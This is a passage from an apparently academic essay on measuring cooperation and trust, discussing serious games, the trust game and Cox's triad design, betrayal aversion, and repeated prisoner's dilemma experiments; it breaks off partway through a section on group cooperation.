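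The researchers found no meaningful differences between the groups that survived and those that didn't in how often they used particular words, including "I" and "we", or in whether their messages were positive or negative in tone. But these are crude measures. One player wrote, "There are 5 of us, if we all do 7, that's only 35", and suggested that everyone invest eight. A word count can't show whether the others agreed to this, or whether they did it. In Ostrom's experiments, talking helped because people agreed on shares and stuck to them.

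The players who did best for themselves did not do the most for the group. Within surviving groups, players with a lower social value orientation were more likely to win, as were those who talked more in the first three rounds. In the pilot, the best predictor of winning was playing a dirty card, and winners were often the players whom others named as their leader. The pilot's researchers suggest that leaders may have understood the game better or, more cynically, may have talked others into choices that helped them win, a possibility that could not arise in a game between strangers who don't talk.

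### Playing for a story and a prize

In a paid public goods game, the experimenter knows exactly what a contribution costs. In Port of Mars, a player who invests a block gives up a slightly better chance of winning a water bottle or advancing towards $1,000. The value of that chance is unknown, and it changes during play, since a player too far behind to win loses nothing by being generous.

Players in the tournament advanced only if their group survived and they had scored more points than most of its members. The prize therefore rewarded them both for keeping the others alive and for beating them.

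Janssen and colleagues relied on the story to motivate people. They report that players in the pilot were emotionally involved and took their group's survival seriously, although they weren't paid for points. That is believable, and paying per decision isn't always better, since Brañas-Garza and colleagues' results suggest that very small sums may not change what people do.

But people who are absorbed in a story may invest because they want to see what happens next, or because they think a good settler would, rather than out of concern for the other players. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much the story influenced decisions. They could find out by giving some groups the same rules without the Mars story. There is some reason to expect a difference, because in work presented at a conference of commons researchers, IASC (2025), a realistic frame helped a commons game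 reproduce known differences between Chilean fishing communities.

### Changing one rule in a video game

A rich game can still be a controlled experiment if researchers change only one thing. Vegt, Visch and colleagues (2016) did this in *Player Experiences and Behaviors in a Multiplayer Game* with a two-player version of Breakout, a computer game in which players use a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Both paddles moved along the bottom of the screen and could not pass each other, so each player could block the other or push them away.

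The two versions differed only in the scoring rule. In the competitive version, the ball took the colour of the paddle that had just hit it, and only that player scored when it broke bricks. In the cooperative version, the ball's colour showed whose turn it was to hit it, and both players scored when it broke bricks. If the wrong player hit the ball, it became useless until someone hit it again.

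Fifteen pairs of students and staff at Delft University of Technology played in separate rooms and met only afterwards. Each pair played two three-minute rounds of each version, in varying order. The instructions announced two types of game but did not explain how they differed. Software recorded the position of the paddles, every collision between them, every hit and the score. Vegt and colleagues used these data to sort play, ten seconds at a time, into four patterns:

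| What the players did | Competitive version | Cooperative version |
|---|---|---|
| Helped, by making room for each other | 8% | 38% |
| Kept to separate halves of the screen | 21% | 36% |
| Ignored each other and chased the ball | 16% | 18% |
| Obstructed each other | 55% | 8% |

The same people played both versions, so differences in personality can't explain the change. On average, they adapted to a new rule that nobody had explained in only about ten seconds. With just 15 pairs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a change from 8% to 55% is too large to dismiss.

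The result is less relevant to social dilemmas than the word "cooperative" suggests. Both players received the same points in that version, so even a selfish player benefited from helping. The experiment shows that people quickly work out how to coordinate without speaking when doing so benefits them, but it doesn't test whether they would give anything up for each other.

The competitive version is more revealing because players did not do what the payoffs encouraged. Vegt and colleagues calculated that each player should try to hit the ball, whatever the other did. Instead, pairs spent more than half their time obstructing each other, which earned them a combined 3 points or so every ten seconds. Pairs who kept to separate halves earned about 5. In interviews, some players said they had blocked the other person for fun, while others had wanted to make their opponent lose the ball or to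 outscore them.

Critics of serious games can fairly object that if people shove each other because it is amusing, their behaviour may be a poor guide to how they treat a colleague. Vegt and colleagues found that players kept to separate halves more in later rounds, so some of the fun may wear off. Bare games don't fully avoid the problem, since a few of Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants also cared mainly about beating the others. A researcher who logs only the score can't tell malice from amusement, but Vegt and colleagues could, at least roughly, because they also watched recordings and interviewed the players.

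### Games designed to study trust

Other researchers have built games around trust itself, though most are still closer to proposals than to finished experiments. *Trust-ya* (Huang, Jung and colleagues, 2021) presents a betting game about leaders and followers. *The Trust Game* (Kuijpers, Lukosch and Verbraeck, 2021) describes a board game about haulage companies, made in Delft and unrelated to the two-player trust game. *The Game of Trust* (De Siqueira Braga, Niemann and colleagues, 2017) turns a supply chain into a game because companies are reluctant to share data about their business relationships.

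| Game | What researchers record | Who had played it | What they planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-ya | Who backs whom, each player's savings and what they buy | The research team in about six design sessions, then anonymous games with 7 and 8 players | Software players that influence how a group behaves |
| Delft Trust Game | Observers' notes and a discussion after play | Six experts, in one session | Numerical measures, such as how often players meet their obligations |
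| Game of Trust | Every offer, delivery and quality check, and a short questionnaire each round | Developers and doctoral students on paper, then first tests of the software | A large experiment in October 2017 |

In Trust-ya, each player can take a couple of coins from a central pile or direct them to someone else, who can gamble with them. The recipient then decides how much of any winnings to share with their backers, and may keep everything. In ordinary rounds, a gamble of i coins pays

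(2^(i/2) − 1) × v × 50/N,

where v is the value of a randomly drawn card and N is the number of players. With eight players and a card worth 5, a gamble of 2 coins pays about 31. If seven players each direct 2 coins to the eighth, that person can gamble 14 coins and win about 3,969. Seven separate gambles of 2 coins with the same card would bring in about 217 altogether.

The group therefore does best by backing a single person, who can then betray all the others. Players can't talk. They can only buy emoji, which have no value in the game, to display beside their names. In both anonymous games, one or two leaders soon emerged, and the winner typically ended with about a quarter of the wealth. Huang and colleagues see this as the kind of status hierarchy that sociologists describe. But such a steeply growing payoff gives people a strong reason to gather around a leader whether or not they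 care about status, so leadership alone doesn't support that interpretation.

A player known as Bob bought many hamburger emoji, the cheapest symbol, and won the first game. The team then came to associate hamburgers with Bob and with winning. This is only an anecdote about colleagues who knew each other, but it suggests how a group could give meaning to a symbol that had none. An experimenter could test the idea by varying which symbols players can buy.

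The Delft game is about truck platooning, in which trucks use communication technology to drive close behind one another and save fuel. Four players run haulage companies that must agree on who drives in front. The lead truck earns the most and the last truck the least. The players know something about one another's reputations and hold strategy cards that can harm the others, for example by taking away their drivers.

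During the test session, some players refused to deal with companies that their briefing described as untrustworthy. The people running those companies could do nothing to change this and became frustrated. Kuijpers and colleagues conclude that they created a situation with little trust, but the players were largely following their briefing. Distrust that comes from a briefing may work quite differently from distrust that people develop after being cheated.

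In the Game of Trust, players buy and sell goods of high or low quality, and sellers can pass off poor goods as good ones. A buyer can pay to check a delivery or trust the label. Trusting the label saves money but is risky, because a buyer who unknowingly resells mislabelled goods pays the penalty if the next buyer checks them. This makes the game a sensible way to observe trust.

The designers also convert each transaction into scores for aspects of trustworthiness. The score for keeping promises is 1 minus the delay divided by the promised delivery time, so goods promised in four rounds and delivered in five score 0.75. Other scores are harder to defend. A player counts as loyal if they trade with only one partner, although they may have received only one acceptable offer. A transaction scores zero for credibility whenever the buyer checks the goods, even if the seller was honest.

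A questionnaire after each round asks players how much they trust their partners, and the designers compare the answers with the calculated scores. In the first tests, the two nearly matched for some transactions and differed widely for others. *A Novel Serious Game for Trust-Related Data Collection in Supply Chains*, the follow-up paper by Niemann, Elischberger and colleagues, adds software for running and analysing larger experiments. The software won't show which measure is right when the two disagree. Players' answers may reflect whom they like, and a buyer may skip a check because it costs too much rather than because they trust the seller.

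### Inferring relationships from speech and play

Questionnaires interrupt a game, and people may give the answers they think they should. Frommel, Sagl and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing Affiliation*, tried to infer how players felt about each other from their behaviour instead. They recruited 23 pairs of strangers online to play a maze game while talking over an audio link. One player moved the walls and the other collected gems, so neither could score alone. After five minutes they swapped roles and played again.

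Frommel and colleagues recorded the players' voices, faces and moves, and extracted 75 measurements for each person, such as the length of pauses, the words they used and how often they blinked. Afterwards, players rated their partner on 11 items covering qualities such as trust, honesty, fairness and reliability. The researchers call the result "affiliation". They then trained statistical models on most of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

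The best model, which used only what people said, told high ratings from low ones with an accuracy score of 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting the exact rating was much harder, and the best model explained only 20% of the differences between people. Players gave higher ratings when they took more turns in the conversation and left shorter pauses, while the number of gems they collected mattered little. The results are promising, but 46 people is a small sample for 75 measurements, and the best of many models will have scored well partly by chance. The cutoff between high and low was also the middle of this group's ratings, so a rating of 5 out of 7 counted as low.

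The models also depend on questionnaires, because they learn to predict the answers to one. If people say they trust a partner whom they wouldn't trust with $10, the model's predictions will have the same error. Adding a two-player trust game at the end, with the same partner and real money, would show whether lively conversation predicts trusting behavior as well as kind ratings.

Commercial games offer far more data. Bisberg, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Communication patterns predict team skill in multiplayer online games*, studied messages between members of clans, or player-run teams, in World of Tanks. Clans with higher ratings sent more chat messages before battles, and teams that used voice chat during battle also ranked higher. This resembles the finding from Port of Mars, but in a setting that no researcher arranged. It has the same weakness, because committed players may both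 talk more and fight better. The ratings also measure success against other clans, which doesn't require members to give anything up for each other.

Frommel and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment that comes closer to identifying a cause. Ansgar Depping and Regan Mandryk found that games in which players depend on each other can build trust, and that the effect was fully explained by players taking more conversational turns. If so, designers may be able to create trust just by giving people something they have to talk about.

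### Measuring cooperation and teaching it

Many serious games exist to teach people to work together, and a good teaching game can be a poor way to measure cooperation. In the start-up game that Almås and Giæver studied, facilitators and a subject expert helped the groups throughout, including with their collaboration. A teacher would want that help, but a researcher running an experiment could not then tell how well a group would have cooperated alone. A teaching game can also succeed when every group cooperates perfectly, as long as people learn something, but a researcher who wants to know why some groups cooperate needs to compare them with groups that don't.

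Almås and Giæver also criticise other researchers for assuming that group members are collaborating just because they can interact. In one meta-analysis they cite, fewer than half of the studies of group play explained how and why the participants played together. During their own first session, most students seemed engaged, but some sat in silence and looked uninterested, which researchers would have missed if they had counted everyone in the room as collaborating.

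The Delft game's designers want both to study how trust affects collaboration and to make people in the transport industry aware of that effect. After the frustrating test session, they proposed starting with three rounds of low trust, followed by two of high trust. That order would probably make a better lesson, but it is a flaw in an experiment, because players would have had more practice by the time trust was high, and any improvement might come from that. To separate the effects of trust and practice, half of the groups would need to play the rounds in the opposite order.

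### How much control richer games give up

When researchers add roles, trade, events, chat and a story to a game all at once, the results become hard to explain. Group survival differed between the pilot and the tournament of Port of Mars, at 95% in one and 37% in the other, and there are too many possible reasons for the gap. At a 2025 conference, the organisers of an IASC panel on games and experiments called for researchers to "make sense of contradictory findings" in the study of shared resources. Rich games will add to those contradictions if every team builds its own and runs it only once.

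Supporters can reply that researchers can run controlled experiments with rich games. Vegt and colleagues changed only the scoring rule, and they recommend breaking complex games down into separate goals that designers can vary one at a time. Janssen and colleagues suggest changing the number of event cards on which nothing happens. That would let researchers test how unknown events affect cooperation, which was the main reason for building Port of Mars. So far they can't tell whether such events make people cooperate more, less or differently, because every group has faced them. The tournament's researchers also report finding nothing to explain why some groups coped with surprises better than others.

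The harder problem is finding enough players. Each group of five yields only one result, survival or collapse, and the tournament took more than five months to produce 33 usable groups. If a third of groups normally survive, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to one half would require about 130 groups under each of two sets of rules, or about 1,300 players in all. Putting the game online makes this possible in principle, but the researchers say recruiting people for group experiments has become harder since the pandemic.

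A simpler approach is to start with a bare game and add one feature at a time. The commons experiments did this by letting players talk, so researchers can be fairly confident that talking helps. Researchers could also add roles to a public goods game by giving players different resources that they have to trade, or add surprise through an event that the instructions don't mention. The game would still have a payoff formula, so researchers could compare what people did with what selfish players would do. But it would probably be less absorbing than a game about a doomed settlement on Mars, and if involvement itself changes how people cooperate, researchers can observe that effect only in a game that people care about.

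## What a transfer in the trust game measures

The money investors send in the trust game is as hard to interpret as a contribution to a public good. Economists usually call it trust and have used it to compare people and countries. These comparisons are valid only if people who send more are more trusting.

### Whether sending money pays

The 32 investors in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's original experiment sent very different amounts. According to EconPort, six sent $5 and five sent all $10. On average, the 32 investors lost 50 cents. Of the 28 trustees whose investor had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent.

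Berg and colleagues then showed a summary of these results to 28 new pairs. Investors could take it as a warning, because so many trustees had kept the money, or as encouragement, because transfers of $5 had brought back $7.17 on average and transfers of $10 had brought back $10.20. The new investors sent an average of $5.36, only 20 cents more than the first group. But half of them sent exactly $5 or $10, up from about a third, which is how people looking for a profit might respond. Trustees also returned more, and investors made an average profit of $1.10. With so few pairs, most of these changes could be due to chance.

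Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Investors sent half their money on average, and trustees returned 37% of what they had available, according to Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*. Investors need a return of one third to break even, so 37% typically gives them only a small profit. Colin Camerer concluded in a 2003 survey that the return to trust is around zero. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, argue that if people saw the transfer only as an investment, they would keep making bad investments.

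But how much investors get back depends on the version of the game. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes two experiments in which trustees started with no money of their own, and investors got back only 60% and 47% of what they had sent. In Kovacs and colleagues' experiment, trustees said they would return about 9 units for a transfer of 5, and investors expected 9.

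In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin found that people send less when the experimenters pay participants at random and when the partner is simulated. People also send less in Africa than in North America. Trustees return less when they are students, when they play both roles and when the multiplier is lower. Playing double-blind made no significant difference. In their *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 games, differences in experimental procedure explained about 40% of the variation in trust. Anyone comparing two countries therefore has to check that the experimenters ran the same game in both.

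A later analysis by Van Den Akker, van Assen and colleagues combined 174 comparisons of men and women. Men sent about a fifth of a standard deviation more than women, but did not differ significantly from them in how much they returned. Men may trust strangers more, or they may mind the risk less.

### Reasons for sending money

An investor who sends $5 may expect a profit. Most people have this motive in mind when they call the transfer trust, and it clearly matters. Kovacs and colleagues asked 7,236 people in six countries how much they would expect back if they sent 5 of their 10 units. Among those who expected a profit, 83% sent at least half of their money. But 29% of all investors made choices that did not maximize the money they expected to end up with, and another 27% sent money while expecting only to break even.

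Some of these investors may have sent money out of generosity. Giving is unusually cheap in the trust game, because each dollar the investor gives up brings the trustee three.

Willingness to take risks could also affect how much investors send, since two investors with the same expectations may differ in how willing they are to gamble. Experimenters have found little sign of this. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, cite two studies in which people's choices between lotteries were unrelated to how much they sent, but suspect that those lotteries were too unlike the trust game to be a good test.

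A person who dislikes being betrayed will send less than their expectations and taste for risk would suggest, while a generous person will send more than trust alone would lead them to. The same $5 could therefore come from a generous person who expects little back or from someone who expects a good return but fears betrayal.

Finally, people may send money because it seems the proper thing to do. Observers regard investors who send more as more moral. David Dunning and colleagues suggest that trusting others is a social norm. Critics reply that if it were, people would punish those who fail to trust, and Cristina Bicchieri and colleagues found that they don't. It seems more plausible that people feel some pressure to show confidence in a stranger but don't treat it as a duty.

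### Subtracting generosity

The economist James Cox designed a way to remove generosity from the total. Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, counts a transfer as trust only if it creates a gain that the trustee could share and exposes the investor to a loss if the trustee keeps too much. Different people play each of three games:

1. Game A is the ordinary trust game.
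2. In game B, the investor has the same choice and the experimenter still triples the money, but the other player can't return any of it. Investors who send money here can't be hoping to get it back.
3. In game C, the investor makes no choice. The experimenter gives each pair the amounts that a pair in game A held after the investor's transfer, and the second player decides how much to hand over.

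Game A is the trust game. Game B is the same except that trustees cannot return any money. In game C, trustees can return money, but the experimenter, not the investor, decides how much they receive, matching the amounts from game A. The average transfer in game A minus the average transfer in game B measures trust. The average return in game A minus the average return in game C measures reciprocity, because trustees in game C have no favour to repay.

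Suppose investors send $6 in game A and $4 in game B. Cox would attribute $4 to generosity and $2 to trust. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single investor who would choose both amounts. In game B, sending $6 would leave the investor with $4 and the other player with $28. The investor prefers to send $4, keeping $6 and leaving the other player with $22. In game A, if the investor sends $6 and the trustee returns nothing, the two players end up with the same $4 and $28 that the investor turned down in game B. An investor who accepts that risk must have some hope of getting money back.

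In Cox's first data, 30 investors sent $6.00 on average in game A and 38 sent $5.81 in game B. Cox concluded that the experiment provided no evidence of trust. But with so few people, the margin of error was about $1.30, so trust could still have accounted for more than a dollar of the average transfer.

The version Cox published in 2004 used different data and reached a different conclusion. According to EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, 26 of 32 investors sent money in game A, and 13 sent everything. In game B, 19 of 30 sent money they could not get back. Investors sent significantly more in game A than in game B, and trustees returned significantly more in game A than in game C, so Cox found both trust and reciprocity.

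The finding about trust has held up better than the one about reciprocity. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) repeated the comparison with people from an online job market and found trust but not reciprocity. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Americans recruited online. Trustees whose money arrived automatically did not return significantly less than those whose investor had chosen to send it. Returning money may therefore reflect a trustee's willingness to share more than gratitude for being trusted.

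Cox's subtraction assumes that generosity accounts for the same amount in both games, which may not be true. Someone who would give away $4 in game B might stop thinking about charity once a profit is possible, in which case the whole $6 in game A is a bet. The method also yields only a group average, so it can't show which investors were trusting.

Kovacs and colleagues had the same people play a trust game and a dictator game, which allowed them to compare individuals. They also asked about expected returns and had people choose between lotteries. The table shows how much of the variation in transfers each measure explained when they considered it separately:

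| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | 12.5% |
| Expected return | 6.6% |
| Choice of lottery | 1.3% |
| Ten personal characteristics, such as age and education | 1.3% |

Kovacs and colleagues conclude that altruism or concern for fairness is the best single predictor of sending. But the comparison probably favours the dictator game. Dividing 10 units with a stranger in that game closely resembles sending part of 10 units to a stranger, so people who like to pick the middle option will do so in both. Kovacs and colleagues also measured expectations with a single question after the transfer and did not pay for accurate answers. Careless answers make expectations look less important than they are. Together, all the measures and the differences between countries left 82% of the variation in sending unexplained.

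### Betrayal and bad luck

Cox's subtraction also doesn't separate expectations, risk and betrayal, because none of them can affect a transfer in game B. Bohnet and Zeckhauser separated betrayal from ordinary risk by comparing a person who might cheat with a random draw that might turn out badly.

The investor could choose a sure $10 for each player or take a chance between two other outcomes. In the better one, both players got $15. In the worse one, the investor got $8 and the other player got $22. In the trust game, the other player chose between these two outcomes. In the "risky dictator game", a draw from an urn decided, but another person still received the second payoff. In a third version, the investor faced the same gamble with no second player.

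Investors stated the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would take the gamble. The experimenters compared this figure with the true chance, which the investors did not know. If the true chance was at least that high, the investor took the gamble. Otherwise, the investor got $10. Investors had no reason to exaggerate, because someone who asked for 60% but would have accepted 40% could miss a gamble they wanted.

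The lowest acceptable chance, p, makes the gamble exactly as good as the sure outcome:

p = (U(sure) − U(bad)) / (U(good) − U(bad))

Here U is the value the investor places on each outcome. For an investor who cares only about average earnings, p is (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29. By design, this was close to the true chance. Nine of the 31 trustees chose to split the money evenly, and 29 of the 100 marbles the experimenters put in the urn were white.

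| | Average lowest acceptable chance | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble alone (25 people) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Risky dictator game (29 pairs) | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game (31 pairs) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Investors demanded much better odds from a person than from an urn, although the payoffs were identical. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the difference betrayal aversion. We can express it in dollars by assuming that betrayal feels like losing another c dollars. The bad outcome is then worth 8 − c, and p becomes (2 + c)/(7 + c). An answer of 0.54 implies a c of about $3.90, while 0.32 implies only about 35 cents. For an investor with the average answers, betrayal was about $3.50 worse than the same loss by chance.

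This probably overstates the effect, because people may have understood the two questions differently. The most common answer in both gambles was the break-even chance, which suggests that many people calculated it. Investors who were asked how likely a trustworthy partner had to be before they would invest may instead have guessed how many people are trustworthy, or given a figure that seemed respectable. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the way they asked could have affected the answers.

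Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, ran similar comparisons in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and also found that people were less willing to take a risk when another person controlled the outcome. If this pattern holds, small transfers are poor evidence that investors think badly of others. For example, an investor who believes that half of all trustees are honest will keep the money if they require a 54% chance that their trustee is honest.

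### Survey answers and transfers

Survey researchers were asking people whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful" long before economists had the trust game. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues tested whether the answers predicted behaviour. They surveyed 258 Harvard students, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a trust game. The students met their partners, and then one of each pair could send the other up to $15, which the experimenters doubled.

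None of ten broad questions about trusting attitudes predicted how much students sent. An index of the standard questions did predict how much they returned, with a correlation of 0.34. Students who said that others could be trusted were more trustworthy themselves. They may have judged other people by their own standards.

Questions about what students had done in the past predicted transfers better. Students who more often lent money or possessions to friends, or left their door unlocked, sent more (a correlation of 0.22). They also put a higher value on an envelope, addressed to them and containing $10, that the experimenters would drop in public for a stranger to find. But the correlation explains only about 5% of the variance in transfers.

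Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same procedure and got the same results (*Measuring trust*, 2018). The procedure may partly explain the results, because students knew who their partner was. They generally sent more to people they had known longer or shared more friends with, so their transfers partly measured trust in a particular person, whereas the survey question is about people in general.

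Experiments with anonymous games have had different results. In an experiment with German households, published in 2003, Ernst Fehr and others found that survey measures of trust were correlated with sending money but not with trustworthiness. Kovacs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between transfers and answers to the standard question. These results don't necessarily contradict the Harvard study, which had only about 98 investors. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13 requires about 460. Glaeser and colleagues said they could not rule out a small positive relationship.

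A single vague question may also be too crude a measure of what someone believes about people in general. In *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, Popov and Thielmann (2024) combined several questionnaires, including measures of cynicism and general trust, into one score for how well people think of others. They had selected two games because a player's result depended on what others would do, and the score predicted cooperative choices in both. Beliefs about people in general do seem to affect such choices, even if the answer to one survey question barely reflects them.

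### The same person on different days

If a transfer measures a lasting trait, people should make similar choices from one week to the next. In *Variability in repeated economic games*, Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022) had 154 people in Britain play 16 trust games in each of ten sessions over three weeks. Before each game, participants saw how many tokens they would have to send and how likely the partner was to share, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they wanted to play. In the first and last sessions, they also answered three survey questions about trust.

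The game decisions had a reliability of 0.11, where 1 would mean that all the remaining variation came from lasting differences between people. The survey answers from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.62. Safra and colleagues see this as evidence that people's decisions in the game are unstable while their survey answers are fairly stable.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.11 describes a single decision and 0.62 describes an average of three answers. If the remaining variation were unrelated from one decision to the next, an average of 16 decisions would have a reliability of about 0.66. The true figure is probably lower, since a bad mood can affect a whole session. Still, the higher reliability of an average would help to explain a surprising result. Safra and colleagues had expected survey answers to predict average behaviour over ten sessions much better than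 behaviour in the first session alone, but they found almost no difference.

Their game may also have measured willingness to take risks more than trust. Participants knew their partners were computer programs, which shared at least 65% of the time. A participant who sent 4 tokens gained 4 if the program shared and lost 4 if it did not, so sending 4 tokens earned at least 1.2 on average. Participants did not have to judge a stranger's character, and no other person could benefit from the transfer or betray them. Safra and colleagues cite evidence that people invest similarly in humans and robots, but Johnson and Mislin's larger collection of experiments suggests they do not. An earlier study with human partners found that decisions were stable over a year, but it had only 22 participants.

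### What a partner's record changes

Real investors usually know something about the person they are dealing with. In an experiment by Claudia Keser (2003), investors rated trustees as positive, neutral or negative, and cooperation increased when later investors saw the ratings before deciding. In a field experiment with online sales, buyers paid 8.1% more for the same item from a seller with an established reputation than from a new seller.

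An average rating can hide a seller who cheats only a few customers. *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior* (Ignat, Dang and Shalin, 2019) therefore tested a score based on how a partner had treated the individual player. The score ran from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and took account of erratic behaviour and betrayal. Thirty people in groups of six played four repeated trust games of at least 25 rounds each. They saw no information about their partner, a fixed name such as "Mr. Black", the score, or both the name and the score.

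| Information about the partner | Investors who sent nothing | Trustees who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| Name | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Score | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| Name and score | 12.7% | 4.5% |

Investors also sent a larger share of their money when they had any of this information, and their transfers fell over time only when they had none. The score worked about as well as a name, and showing both did not significantly increase transfers further. With only five groups, small differences between the last three rows mean little.

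The same people sent very different amounts depending on what they knew, so a transfer can't measure only how trusting someone is. The score also changed the trustees' incentives, because a selfish trustee who keeps everything will get a low score and probably less money from that investor later. Investors may have sent more because they trusted their partners more, or because they correctly saw that cheating no longer paid. Many people would say the second reason makes trust unnecessary.

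### What would settle the meaning of a transfer

Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. If it means expecting others to behave well, researchers can measure it without the transfer, by asking investors to predict what trustees will return and paying them for accuracy. The transfer is a better measure if trust means making oneself vulnerable to another person, but researchers must first subtract the money that investors would have given away even if trustees could return nothing.

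One experiment could do both. The same investors would play Cox's games A and B and a new game D. In game D, a computer would set the return by drawing a past trustee's decision at random, and another person would still receive the rest. The investors would know that the odds were the same in games A and D. If an investor sends $3 in game B, $8 in game D and $6 in game A, then $3 is the amount they would give with no hope of a return. The hope of a return adds $5, and reluctance to depend on a person subtracts $2.

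The experimenters would also need to change what investors expect. They could truthfully show some investors the results of a past session in which most trustees returned a profit, and show others the results of a session in which most kept the money. If investors' predictions changed but their transfers did not, the amount sent would be a poor measure of expected trustworthiness. Repeating all three games a month later would show whether the differences between an investor's transfers were stable enough to describe that person, or could describe only the average of a group.

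## Whether findings about pairs carry over to groups

Researchers have closely studied cooperation in pairs for over seventy years. In a pair, each person can see what the other does and can punish a defection by ceasing to cooperate. How far the results apply to groups depends on how much cooperation in pairs relies on that threat.

### How two people keep each other cooperating

In January 1950, Flood and Dresher had two people play a prisoner's dilemma against each other 100 times. The payoffs, in cents, favoured the second player:

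| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | First gets 0.5, second gets 1 | First gets −1, second gets 2 |
| **First player defects** | First gets 1, second gets −1 | First gets 0, second gets 0.5 |

In the Flood-Dresher experiment, two people played a game for 100 rounds. Selfish players who know when the game will end should defect in every round, which would have earned the first player nothing and the second 50 cents. Cooperating in every round would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, according to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. The first player cooperated 68 times and the second 78 times, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. These counts and the earnings imply that both players cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, while the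 first defected alone in 18 and the second in 8.

The first player resented earning less and defected regularly. The second usually retaliated in the next round, and called the first a "stinker" in a log of comments. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. The first player then defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) suggested that people tend to "split the difference" instead. The mathematician John Nash, who had defined the equilibrium, objected that the players were playing one long game, in which each could react to what the other had done, rather than 100 separate games. He described a strategy, which game theorists now call grim, of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. Nash pointed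 out that two players using it are in equilibrium if they don't know when the game will end.

We can use the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars to work out when grim can sustain cooperation. Suppose your partner plays grim, and after each round you play another with probability δ.

1. If you always cooperate, you get $2 in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so you expect 2/(1 − δ) dollars.
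2. If you defect at once, you get $3 in the first round and $1 in each later round. You expect 3 + δ/(1 − δ) dollars.
3. Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half.

The numerator is the gain from defecting once, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between exploiting a cooperator and mutual defection. Here a defector gains a dollar now and loses a dollar in every later round, so cooperation requires an average of at least one later round.

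The condition assumes that your partner is playing grim. If your partner might instead always defect, cooperating in the first round costs you a dollar whatever your partner does, and it brings an extra dollar in each later round only if your partner plays grim. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the chance that your partner plays grim is at least (1 − δ)/δ.

| Chance of another round | Expected earnings from cooperating with a grim partner | Expected earnings from defecting | Confidence needed that the partner plays grim |
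|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.67 | $3.33 | Cooperating never pays |
| 50% | $4 | $4 | 100% |
| 75% | $8 | $6 | 33% |
| 90% | $20 | $12 | 11% |

### What pairs do in the laboratory

Early experiments gave conflicting results. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, blamed differences in technique. Later experimenters let a random draw end each repeated game, told players the odds, and had them play many such games with different partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 of these studies, including a few with one-shot games, for a total of 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game:

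| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another round too unlikely for grim to sustain cooperation | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Another round likely enough | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Likely enough even if half of partners always defect | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The threat of lasting defection clearly matters, but in some of the experiments that met the condition, most people still defected. People seem to need a margin of safety in case their partner doesn't cooperate. For the payoffs above, the condition in the last row requires a two-thirds chance of another round.

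Experience also affects how much people cooperate. Using payoffs from an early experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases first-round cooperation by 14 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Luck in earlier games also affected people's choices. They were more likely to cooperate after a game that happened to last longer, and 12 points more likely if their previous partner had started by cooperating.

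Most players in an experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008) used simple strategies. The payoffs were equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. An estimated 40% of players played tit for tat, 21% played grim, 30% always defected, and the rest played a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting.

These players appear to have been pursuing their own long-run gain. In a later study by Dreber and colleagues, most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. Players who gave more in a dictator game cooperated more only when threats could not sustain cooperation. If threats are less effective in groups, concern for others may therefore matter more there than in a lasting pair.

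### Why the threat is weaker in a group

The payoffs alone don't make cooperation harder in groups. Suppose the four-person public goods game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 ends at random, and everyone plays the grim strategy, contributing everything until somebody holds back and nothing afterward. A player gets 32 tokens a round if all contribute, 44 by free riding once, and 20 after cooperation collapses. For cooperation to hold, the chance of another round must be at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), or one half, the same as in the pair.

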